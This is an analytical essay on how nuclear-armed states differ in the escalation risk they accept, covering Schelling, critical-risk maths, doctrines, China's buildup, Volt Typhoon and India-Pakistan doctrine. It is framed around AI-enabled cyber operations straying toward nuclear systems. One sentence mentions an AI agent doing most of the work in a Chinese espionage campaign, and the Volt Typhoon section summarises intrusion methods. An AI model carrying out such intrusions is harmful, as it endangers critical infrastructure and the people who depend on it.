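# How nuclear-armed states differ in the escalation risk they accept, and what this means for AI-enabled cyber operations

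## What it means for a state to accept escalation risk

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that these states held a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026. None of their governments wants a nuclear war, but governments do things that make one slightly more likely, such as fighting over a border or breaking into a rival's military networks, and they differ in how far they will go. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about how much of this risk a state will accept, and why.

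Researchers who study cyber operations run by AI agents worry that an agent could stray into computers connected to an adversary's nuclear forces. A state with a good intelligence service can find out which computers those are, but the researchers claim that this knowledge isn't enough, because two states that understand a rival's nuclear systems equally well may still accept different amounts of risk. Some leaders hold back because they recognise what a catastrophe would mean. Others take chances because they fear losing power, or because their doctrine allows more brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of war so that the other side gives way first. The researchers' main example of a state that takes chances is Russia, because of the 2017 NotPetya malware attack and Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine.

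The claim that nuclear-armed states differ in the escalation risk they accept is plausible but vague, because "accepting risk" could refer to what a leader thinks, how a state sets up its forces, or what its officials say in public.

### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The two sides often disagree about what counts. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian leaders saw this as a major escalation.

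Escalation is *deliberate* when a government takes a step it knows the other side will regard as escalation. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy. Escalation is *inadvertent* when a government acts intentionally but fails to foresee the effect on the other side. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north into Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Escalation is *accidental* when nobody intended the act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers attacked London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid helped bring on the Blitz.

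Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds *catalytic* escalation, in which a third party sets two others against each other. In Johnson's example, hackers posing as someone else attack a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which warn of attack and carry launch orders. The state mistakes the hack for the prelude to a first strike. Johnson also thinks the categories overlap. For example, a leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm acts deliberately, but in response to an accident.

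Threats of retaliation can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a government that doesn't know where a line is can't be deterred from crossing it. The other side would have to disclose the line, and governments are reluctant to reveal their vulnerabilities. How often inadvertent escalation leads to war is disputed. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That seems right historically, but a war authorised by one side can still be one that the other provoked by mistake. China's leaders authorised their intervention in Korea, which UN commanders had not meant to provoke.

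The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described one with 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965), from minor crisis manoeuvres to "spasm or insensate war". Firebreaks, thresholds that both sides recognise and hesitate to cross, separate some of the rungs. The most important one lies between conventional and nuclear weapons. Johnson points out that states can skip rungs or climb down, and that the two sides may have different ideas of which rung they are on. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of how language models choose in nuclear scenarios, borrows from Kahn's ladder but keeps only three ordered levels: no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force.

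The economist Thomas Schelling thought the real danger of escalation lay in what governments cannot fully control, rather than in the steps they deliberately choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he began with a problem of credibility. If a government threatens to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, its rival will not believe it, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But the government can do something that makes war somewhat more likely and that it cannot fully control, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He gave the example of a passenger in a boat who threatens to drown everyone aboard unless another passenger rows. Nobody believes the threat, but people pay attention if the passenger starts rocking the boat. Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where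 a person may slip despite every effort not to, and where neither that person nor the onlookers know exactly how great the risk is.

A government therefore cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to act in ways that leave everyone less sure they can control the conflict, such as widening the fighting, bringing in new weapons or taking on headstrong allies. In Schelling's account, then, a state that accepts escalation risk accepts some probability of all-out war.

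### The critical risk

Suppose a leader in a crisis must either stand firm or concede. If the leader stands firm, the other side gives way with probability 1 − r, and the leader gains v. With probability r the crisis ends in disaster, which costs D. Conceding costs c. On average, standing firm is worth (1 − r)v − rD and conceding is worth −c, so the leader does better by standing firm as long as

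(1 − r)v − rD > −c

Collecting the terms in r gives

r < (v + c) / (v + D)

The right-hand side is the *critical risk*, an idea that the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg used in his work on blackmail around 1959. It is the highest probability of disastrous escalation a state will accept rather than give way, which makes it a definition of escalation tolerance. Schelling analyzes a similar case in which the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds, gets 0 if it makes no threat, and loses Y if disaster occurs. The threat is then worth making only if the probability of accidental disaster is below 1/(1 + Y), which is the same formula with v = 1 and c = 0. Schelling adds that the risk must also be large enough to make the other side comply. Sometimes no level of risk satisfies both conditions, and then the threat is not worth making.

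To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth v = 10 and disaster would mean a loss of D = 1000. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between the numbers matter.

- If conceding costs c = 20, an embarrassment, the critical risk is 30/1010, or about 3 per cent.
- If the leader expects to be overthrown after conceding, so that c = 500, it is 510/1010, or about 50 per cent.
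- If conceding costs 20 again but the leader discounts disaster and puts D at only 100, it is 30/110, or about 27 per cent.

The second leader wants the prize no more than the first does and fears nuclear war just as much, but will run about seventeen times the risk because of the fear of overthrow. In the formula, restraint born of fear is a large D. Brinkmanship is harder to place because it is a way of using r. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear launch systems, compares a contest between two nuclear-armed states to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one side's critical risk is 3 per cent and the other's is 27, then at any shared risk between those figures the first side should swerve and the second should not. A government that believes it is the second side has a reason to push the risk up, which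 is dangerous because both governments may believe this.

Real leaders do not know r, and nobody can measure v, c and D on a common scale. Different explanations can also produce the same critical risk. The leader who discounts disaster has a critical risk of 27 per cent, and so does one who takes disaster entirely seriously (D = 1000) and puts the cost of conceding at about 265. An observer who saw both stand firm at a risk of 20 per cent could not tell which was which. This is a serious problem for explaining a state's behaviour, because after the event some value of c or D will account for almost anything. The observer can distinguish the explanations only with separate evidence about the leader's fears, or by seeing whether the behaviour changes when those fears change.

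The formula also treats a crisis as one decision, although risk builds up over time. Schelling imagines a 1 per cent danger of disaster for each week that the other side holds out. If leaders had to commit in advance, a critical risk of 3 per cent would allow about three weeks, one of 27 per cent about 32 weeks, and one of 50 per cent about 70. But suppose three weeks pass safely and the other side looks as if it might give way in another three. The leader with the 3 per cent limit faces the same calculation as at the start, because the earlier risk is in the past, so another three weeks look acceptable. A leader who would never have agreed to a 20 per cent chance of disaster could end up running one in instalments. Schelling compares getting through those weeks safely with surviving a round of Russian roulette, which gives nobody a reason to think the game is safe.

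States do not decide as single minds. Schelling writes that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders is an imperfect system for making decisions, and that the outcome may depend on who is in the room or which studies are ready. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that emotions can bring chance into the bargaining in ways that cost–benefit models do not predict. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, expects each adversary to have its own goals, worldview and propensity for risk, and offers no universal guide to making it hold back. Statistical studies have variously found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes these differences to different crises following different logics.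 If so, a state's critical risk in one crisis may be a poor guide to its critical risk in the next, because v and c depend on the dispute as much as on the state.

### Risk accepted, created and advertised

A state's escalation tolerance is easy to confuse with the risk its *posture* creates or the risk it advertises through nuclear signalling. Posture is the forces, deployments and launch procedures a state actually has, as distinct from what it declares. Nuclear signalling covers statements, exercises, deployments and alerts meant to make others think about nuclear use. A government that is cautious about escalation can still have a dangerous posture or signal heavily.

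Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, offers a way to think about the created risk. In his model a conventional war between nuclear powers can end at any moment, either in a conventional victory or in an unintended nuclear exchange. Let p be the defender's chance of winning conventionally, n the rate at which the war might turn nuclear, and α a constant for how fast conventional wars finish. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

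n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the sides are evenly matched, because such wars last longer and leave more time for nuclear escalation. With α = 1 and n = 0.1, an evenly matched war (p = 0.5) carries a nuclear risk of about 2.4 per cent, and a lopsided one (p = 0.9) about 0.9 per cent.

A state's nuclear posture affects n. In Schram's model, n is higher for states that are accident-prone, leave launch decisions to local commanders or machines, have larger arsenals, or use battlefield nuclear weapons. Fighting near critical nuclear infrastructure also raises it. The model implies that aggressive behavior can be a misleading sign of a state's tolerance for escalation risk. Because longer wars carry more nuclear risk, a government that fears escalation may strike harder to finish quickly. Schram interprets the Soviet repression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 and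 India's actions in Kashmir in 2019 this way. He leaves for later work the possibility that a heavy initial attack itself makes nuclear use more likely, which could reverse the result if the effect is large.

Entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or bases between nuclear and conventional forces, is another source of created risk, and it does not depend on how bold a state's leaders are. Kristensen and Korda count five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) with missiles in service that can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy who bombs such missiles in a conventional war may unintentionally destroy part of a nuclear deterrent. A state that sees one coming cannot be sure which kind of warhead it carries.

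Of the three, only advertised risk is easy to observe, because governments display it deliberately. Accepted risk depends on what leaders would do under pressure, which outsiders can observe only in serious crises, and these are rare. Even then, outsiders can see whether a leader stood firm but have to guess what probability of escalation the leader had in mind. Created risk is partly observable. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. But governments keep their launch procedures secret, and Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open. The New START treaty, which obliged Russia and the United States to exchange data on their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a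 replacement.

Governments can also distort advertised risk more easily than any other measure. A state that wants concessions gains by looking reckless. A government with weak control over its forces has reason to keep quiet about it, as Schelling noted, because no government likes to admit that it might blunder into war.

### Postures and the paradox of stability

*Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), by the political scientist Vipin Narang, is the most complete attempt to find out whether posture makes a difference. Narang studies regional nuclear powers rather than the two superpowers, and sorts their postures into three types.

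A state with a *catalytic* posture has a small and often ambiguous nuclear capability. It tries to bring a powerful friendly state, usually the United States, into a crisis on its side by raising the prospect that it will reveal or use that capability. Narang's cases are South Africa, Israel in its early nuclear decades and Pakistan before its 1998 tests. Under *assured retaliation*, a state builds forces that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, and reserves them for retaliation, as China and India have done. Under *asymmetric escalation*, it prepares to use nuclear weapons first and quickly against a conventional invasion, as France did in the Cold War and Pakistan has done since 1998.

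Narang compared how often states with each posture became targets in armed disputes of varying intensity. He found that asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, while catalytic and assured-retaliation postures did not reliably do so. This challenges the assumption, held by many scholars, that a few survivable weapons are enough to deter attack. The evidence is limited because only two countries supply the cases of asymmetric escalation, and one of them, France, had allied armies between itself and the Soviet Union. However, states tend to adopt that posture when they feel most threatened, which ought to make it look less effective than it is.

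Making early nuclear use believable also raises the created risk, because a state must have weapons ready to move and commanders able to fire them at short notice. These conditions increase n in Schram's model, so deterring more may mean a greater risk of accident. A state might choose this posture because its leaders are unconcerned about disaster, or because it is weak and they fear their neighbour, and the posture looks the same in both cases.

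Narang's finding about assured retaliation fits an older idea, the *stability–instability paradox*, usually credited to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1965. When two states can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, neither will start a nuclear war. But if both are confident of that, smaller conflicts become more likely, because each can fight limited wars, sponsor insurgents or sabotage the other's networks in the belief that none of it will lead to nuclear use.

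*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of coercion in nuclear crises, argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional force if it has a military option that can succeed without crossing certain escalation thresholds, and a strong nuclear retaliatory force behind it. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) formally models the stability-instability paradox by letting states trade power against risk: the more force a challenger uses, the greater the risk that the conflict escalates out of control. This trade-off is sharper when the nuclear balance is less stable. In the model, a challenger also uses less force the more likely it is that the defender cares more about the outcome.

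The paradox conflicts with Schelling's brinkmanship. If small wars are insulated from nuclear war, then fighting one puts no nuclear pressure on anybody. If they aren't, fear of nuclear war should restrain small wars too. Which of these holds in a given rivalry depends on how likely each side's leaders think a small conflict is to escalate, and the two sides may disagree. A state whose leaders believe that r is close to zero will act boldly even without much tolerance for risk.

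### What the nine states declare

Declared doctrine is what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Doctrines differ most clearly on *no first use*, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, only China and India have made this pledge, and most other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Nuclear Postures*, an older chart, summarises each state's conditions for nuclear use. Its entries for North Korea and Russia are out of date, because North Korea passed a new law on nuclear use in September 2022 and Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024. In the table, a year in brackets is the date of the official text behind the entry.

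| State | Pledge of no first use | Declared position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No | Would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners (2022) |
| Russia | No | May answer a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or those of Belarus (2024) |
| United Kingdom | No | Only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies; deliberately vague about when and how |
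| France | No | Only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, to protect vital interests that it does not fully define |
| China | Yes | Will not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances |
| India | Yes, with an exception | Retaliation only, but may answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons (2003) |
| Pakistan | No | Refuses the pledge; officials tie nuclear use to national survival |
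| North Korea | No | May strike first, including when it judges an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces to be imminent (2022) |
| Israel | None | Neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons |

The American, British and French governments use nearly the same phrase, "extreme circumstances", so it would be hard to guess from the wording alone whose leaders would run the greatest risk. Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first are a little more informative, since a state that makes one gives up a threat it could otherwise use. But such a pledge is easy to break, and rivals seldom rely on one. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Western governments largely disbelieved it. Warsaw Pact war plans that came to light after the Cold War gave some support to their doubts, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

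## China and no first use

China's no-first-use pledge is more credible than the Soviet one was. Chinese officials have repeated it since the country's first nuclear test in 1964, and for decades China's nuclear force was too small and slow to be useful for much besides retaliation. But that force has more than doubled since 2019, and over roughly the same period Chinese hackers have gained and kept access to the networks of American power and water companies.

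### The pledge

China's fullest recent statement of its no-first-use policy is a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which the State Council Information Office published that November. It commits China to "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances" and promises unconditionally never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. On 16 October 2026 Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that the policy had not changed and would not change, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026). Li also rejected three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that China's forces are far smaller than theirs.

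China's early leaders wanted nuclear weapons so that nobody could subject them to nuclear blackmail, and they thought a few would be enough. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. If a few surviving weapons can do that much damage, a country gains very little by striking first. But Mao also called nuclear weapons a paper tiger, so it's hard to know how much he feared them.

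China's 2013 defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge, and some Western analysts wondered whether China was abandoning it. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, replied that the white paper simply had a different format from earlier ones (Cheng 2025, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*). White papers in 2019 and 2025 included the pledge again. Cheng infers that Chinese officials now know how closely foreigners read these documents, so another omission would probably be deliberate. That makes the pledge slightly more informative than most declared doctrine, because outsiders could learn something from its removal, although China gives up almost nothing by repeating it in peacetime.

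### More warheads, at shorter notice

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports about 350 new missile silos, 320 of them in three fields in the northern deserts. The Defense Department believes that more than 100 of these already hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, but it could have happened without being seen.

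American forecasts of China's arsenal have a mixed record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its projection of 1,500 by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile. China is building quickly, but there is no good evidence that it is heading for parity with the United States.

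How quickly China could launch probably matters more for escalation than how many warheads it has. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think nearly all the warheads are still in storage. They add that Xi Jinping's purges of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, make him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. American intelligence agencies concluded that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

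Still, China is acquiring what it would need to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. Chinese military writers call this "early warning counterstrike". China has built large radars, put early-warning satellites into orbit (the Pentagon counts five) and dug silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the standard evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such training doesn't establish a formal change of posture, because China may only want the option of launching quickly once a war has begun.

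Launch on warning is hard to reconcile with the pledge. If the warning is correct, China is retaliating before the incoming missiles land, but if it is false, China will have started a nuclear war while its leaders believed they were keeping their promise. A warning system may also detect an incoming missile without showing whether its warhead is nuclear. Cheng cites Hans Kristensen's estimate that leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. In Schram's model, launch on warning would raise n, the rate at which a conventional war might turn nuclear, even if China's leaders were as cautious as ever.

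Zhang thinks the buildup continues China's long-standing nuclear strategy against a different enemy. In the 1980s China aimed its nuclear force at Soviet cities, and it stopped building once it could reach them. That force posed little threat to the United States, but this hardly mattered while the two countries were on good terms. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they worried that American weapons could destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences would stop the rest. On this account, China still aims to be able to retaliate, but it now needs a larger force to do so after an American attack.

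Others suspect that China wants to coerce its neighbours, especially Taiwan. *Returning to an Era of Competition and Nuclear Risk*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American experts' concern that China might threaten nuclear escalation in a Taiwan crisis to force concessions. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) questions whether China still holds to its traditionally limited nuclear aims. In a later essay, summarised by the news site Semafor, Zhao argues that Chinese leaders thought appearing weak was inviting American assertiveness.

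The best evidence that China might use nuclear threats to coerce is the Pentagon's judgement that it is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, since small weapons make limited use more believable. China might also want them to deter American use of similar weapons. However, Cheng finds no exercises that rehearse first use, and the prevailing opinion among Chinese strategists seems to favour keeping the pledge. A government planning to extort concessions with nuclear threats would have reason to weaken the pledge well before a crisis.

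The two explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest. A nuclear force that can certainly retaliate makes it harder for the United States to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan with nuclear threats. China could therefore gain more freedom to fight a conventional war without ever threatening to use a nuclear weapon first, which is another instance of the stability–instability paradox.

### If conventional strikes hit nuclear forces

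The pledge covers every circumstance, but many foreign analysts doubt that China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately said China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in that case. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles at its territory. The foreign ministry called this a personal view. A 2004 Chinese military text, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, lists conventional attacks on nuclear sites and threats to the regime among the situations in which China might make nuclear threats more readily. It also affirms no first use. Cheng argues that China might consider threats compatible with the pledge as long as it did not fire first. The analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks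 the passage may be a bluff.

Caitlin Talmadge argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a war over Taiwan could create a risk of Chinese nuclear use that no one in Washington intended. American forces would attack the missile bases, submarines and command networks that China was using to fight, some of which also serve its nuclear forces. The DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China might well keep enough weapons to retaliate, but its leaders could conclude that the United States was trying to disarm or overthrow them, and consider using nuclear weapons while they still could. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write more generally that non-nuclear weapons that can cripple a state's ability to retaliate may create pressure to strike first.

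Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel find little Chinese interest in using nuclear weapons early in a war. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), which draws on Chinese writings and interviews, they report that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could keep a nuclear war limited once it began. That gives leaders a strong reason not to start one. But the strategists are also confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional, and Cunningham and Fravel worry that this confidence could keep China from seeing how such a war might turn nuclear.

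Both arguments could be right, because Cunningham and Fravel describe what strategists expect in peacetime, while Talmadge describes what leaders might do if their missile bases were being bombed. Leaders who had never expected nuclear danger in a conventional war would be badly prepared for it. Private hints are weak evidence either way, because ambiguity is useful to China. In an earlier article, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) concluded that China tolerates some vagueness about what counts as "first use" mainly to deter American conventional strikes on its nuclear forces.

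The Pentagon believes China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. In the critical-risk formula, this corresponds to a large c, the loss from conceding. A government could tolerate little nuclear risk in nearly every dispute but much more in the one it most expects to fight over.

### The 1969 border clashes

China has faced something like Talmadge's scenario once. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet forces retaliated heavily two weeks later, fighting spread to Xinjiang in August, and Soviet officials began hinting that they might attack China's nuclear installations. In October China's leaders, who feared a surprise attack, left Beijing, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on alert, including the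 nuclear missile units. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments opened border talks that month.

Zhang adds that China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before testing it, and that the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. A weapon meant to stop an invading army is hard to reconcile with a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so at least some officers were willing to consider options that conflicted with the pledge five years after China made it.

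The crisis partly supports both sides of the dispute. China started a fight with a far stronger nuclear power, apparently without expecting such a dangerous response, which looks like the overconfidence Cunningham and Fravel describe. Once its leaders thought their nuclear sites were in danger, they raised the alert level, as Talmadge would expect, but they did not threaten to strike first. One crisis can't settle much, and China's arsenal was then so small that a surprise attack might have destroyed it. Today's larger force ought to make a panicked alert less likely, a possibility Kristensen and colleagues also raise.

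### Leverage without nuclear threats

A state that won't threaten nuclear war needs another way to pressure a stronger opponent. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Cunningham argues that most states in China's position either threaten to use nuclear weapons first or try to build conventional forces that can win outright. China instead chose cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles, an approach Cunningham calls *strategic substitution*.

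Cunningham argues that a crisis sometimes reveals that a state's forces would give it too little leverage in a limited war, which she calls a leverage deficit. In her account, China discovered such a deficit in 1999, when the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade. Chinese leaders needed something they could build quickly, and they wanted threats that an adversary would believe. Matching American conventional power would have taken decades, and a threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute would not have been believable, for the reason Schelling gave. Cyberattacks and missiles could hurt the United States, and Chinese leaders might plausibly choose to use them.

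On this theory, China's no-first-use pledge and its search for cyber weapons have a common cause. But substitutes for nuclear threats are safer only if the other side also sees them as a lesser step. It may not if the satellite or network being attacked supports nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. China can therefore lower the risk it deliberately invokes and still raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

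### Volt Typhoon

The clearest example of such a cyber capability is the work of a hacking group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. In May 2023, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies disclosed that the group had broken into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, an American territory with major military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the intrusions began in mid-2021 and that Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

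The American agencies went further in a joint advisory in February 2024, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, confirmed break-ins mainly at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some networks the hackers had kept access for at least five years. They typically entered through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole administrators' passwords and then used the network's own management tools, so there was little malware to detect. After that they did little except return for fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

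Volt Typhoon's behaviour is unusual for spies. Chinese state groups do steal information on a large scale, and in one campaign an AI agent did most of the work, but a water company holds few secrets that would justify staying in its network for five years. Volt Typhoon also looked for routes from office networks into the equipment that runs pumps and power lines. In one case it reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt such equipment, and feared that it would do so in a major crisis or war. They inferred this purpose from the group's targets and conduct. The advisory describes no actual sabotage, but the inference is strong because espionage explains the pattern so poorly.

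China publicly denied responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. The foreign ministry called the 2023 disclosure disinformation, and in 2024 a Chinese government computer-virus centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to China to win funding. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning.

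The campaign continued after it was exposed. The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built a replacement, and that according to unnamed sources the victims included Energy Department facilities. The security company Dragos found the group still attacking American utilities through 2025 and expects that some of the breaches will never be discovered (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*).

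### Restraint and risk together

China combines nuclear restraint with risk-taking in cyber operations, and if Cunningham is right, the restraint helps to explain the risk-taking. This makes it harder to infer a state's general appetite for risk from its nuclear doctrine, since an analyst who knew only about China's no-first-use pledge would not have predicted Volt Typhoon.

It is less clear that the hacking shows a high escalation tolerance. The hackers have been careful and have broken nothing, as far as anyone has disclosed. China's leaders may simply think the chance of escalation is close to zero, as the strategists in *Dangerous Confidence?* did about conventional war, in which case they could run a dangerous campaign even with a very low critical risk. Leaders who underestimate the danger might pull back if the United States explained how it would interpret an attack on its power grid,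 but leaders who understand the danger and accept it would need a stronger reason to stop. The group's persistence after 2023 is slightly more consistent with leaders who understand the danger. However, China learned from public exposure only that the Americans had noticed the hacking, not that they might go to war over it.

The Energy Department intrusions show how such an estimate could go wrong. The department runs power systems and research laboratories, as well as the plants that build American nuclear warheads. A hacker trying to cut the electricity could end up close to a warhead plant. American officials who found the hacker during a crisis over Taiwan would have to guess why the hacker was there, and they could not work it out from China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

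## India and Pakistan

India has also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan refuses to make that pledge and threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war it is losing. The two countries fought each other directly in 1999 and in May 2025, after both had become nuclear powers, so their doctrines have had a harder test than China's.

### The doctrines

India's cabinet published its nuclear doctrine in January 2003. Under the doctrine, India's response to a nuclear attack on its territory, or on its forces anywhere, "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".

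India's promise of massive retaliation is hard to believe in the case that worries India most. If Pakistan fired one small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks that had crossed the border, India would have to either break its promise or destroy Pakistani cities, and Pakistan would then destroy Indian cities. Pakistani planners may reasonably doubt that India would retaliate on that scale.

Some Indian officials have questioned or qualified India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that India might conceivably strike first against a nuclear-armed state that was about to launch. The next year, the scholar Vipin Narang suggested that India might try to destroy Pakistan's arsenal pre-emptively. Defence minister Manohar Parrikar publicly asked in 2016 why India should bind itself to the pledge, though his ministry called this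 a personal opinion. In 2019 a later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy was still no first use but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances".

The Indian government has never changed its no-first-use doctrine. In October 2026 its delegate at the United Nations, Manish Tewari, repeated an offer to write the pledge into a multilateral treaty, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment* (2026). But loose remarks about the pledge matter to Pakistan, because its commanders would have a reason to disperse their weapons early in a crisis, or to use them, if they thought India might try to destroy those weapons first.

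Pakistan's nuclear doctrine is based on its military weakness relative to India. India spent about $86 billion on its armed forces in 2024 and Pakistan about $10 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Pakistan is also narrow, and several of its main cities lie close to the border. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically.

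Those conditions left room for a smaller war, which the Indian army tried to use with its "Cold Start" plan, announced in 2004. The plan called for quick, shallow attacks that would seize territory before Pakistan could mobilise, without threatening Pakistan's survival. Pakistan responded with *full-spectrum deterrence*, meaning nuclear weapons for every level of conflict, from short-range battlefield weapons to missiles that can reach all of India. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it could fire at an invading force inside Pakistan.

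Pakistan's threat to use short-range nuclear missiles against invading Indian forces is more believable than a threat to destroy Delhi over a few captured villages, but it is also more dangerous. The missiles have to be near the front, where Indian forces could overrun them, and in a fast war their commanders might need advance permission to fire. Pakistani officials insist that top leaders keep control of the weapons. Narang calls Pakistan's posture asymmetric escalation. In the critical-risk formula, losing a war to India would make Pakistan's c very large.

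### Kargil

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The next winter Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. Pakistan's government described the soldiers as Kashmiri militants. India discovered them in early May 1999 and lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line and did not attack elsewhere. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

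Bruce Riedel, who was then advising President Bill Clinton on the region, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, denied this and said the weapons were not yet usable.

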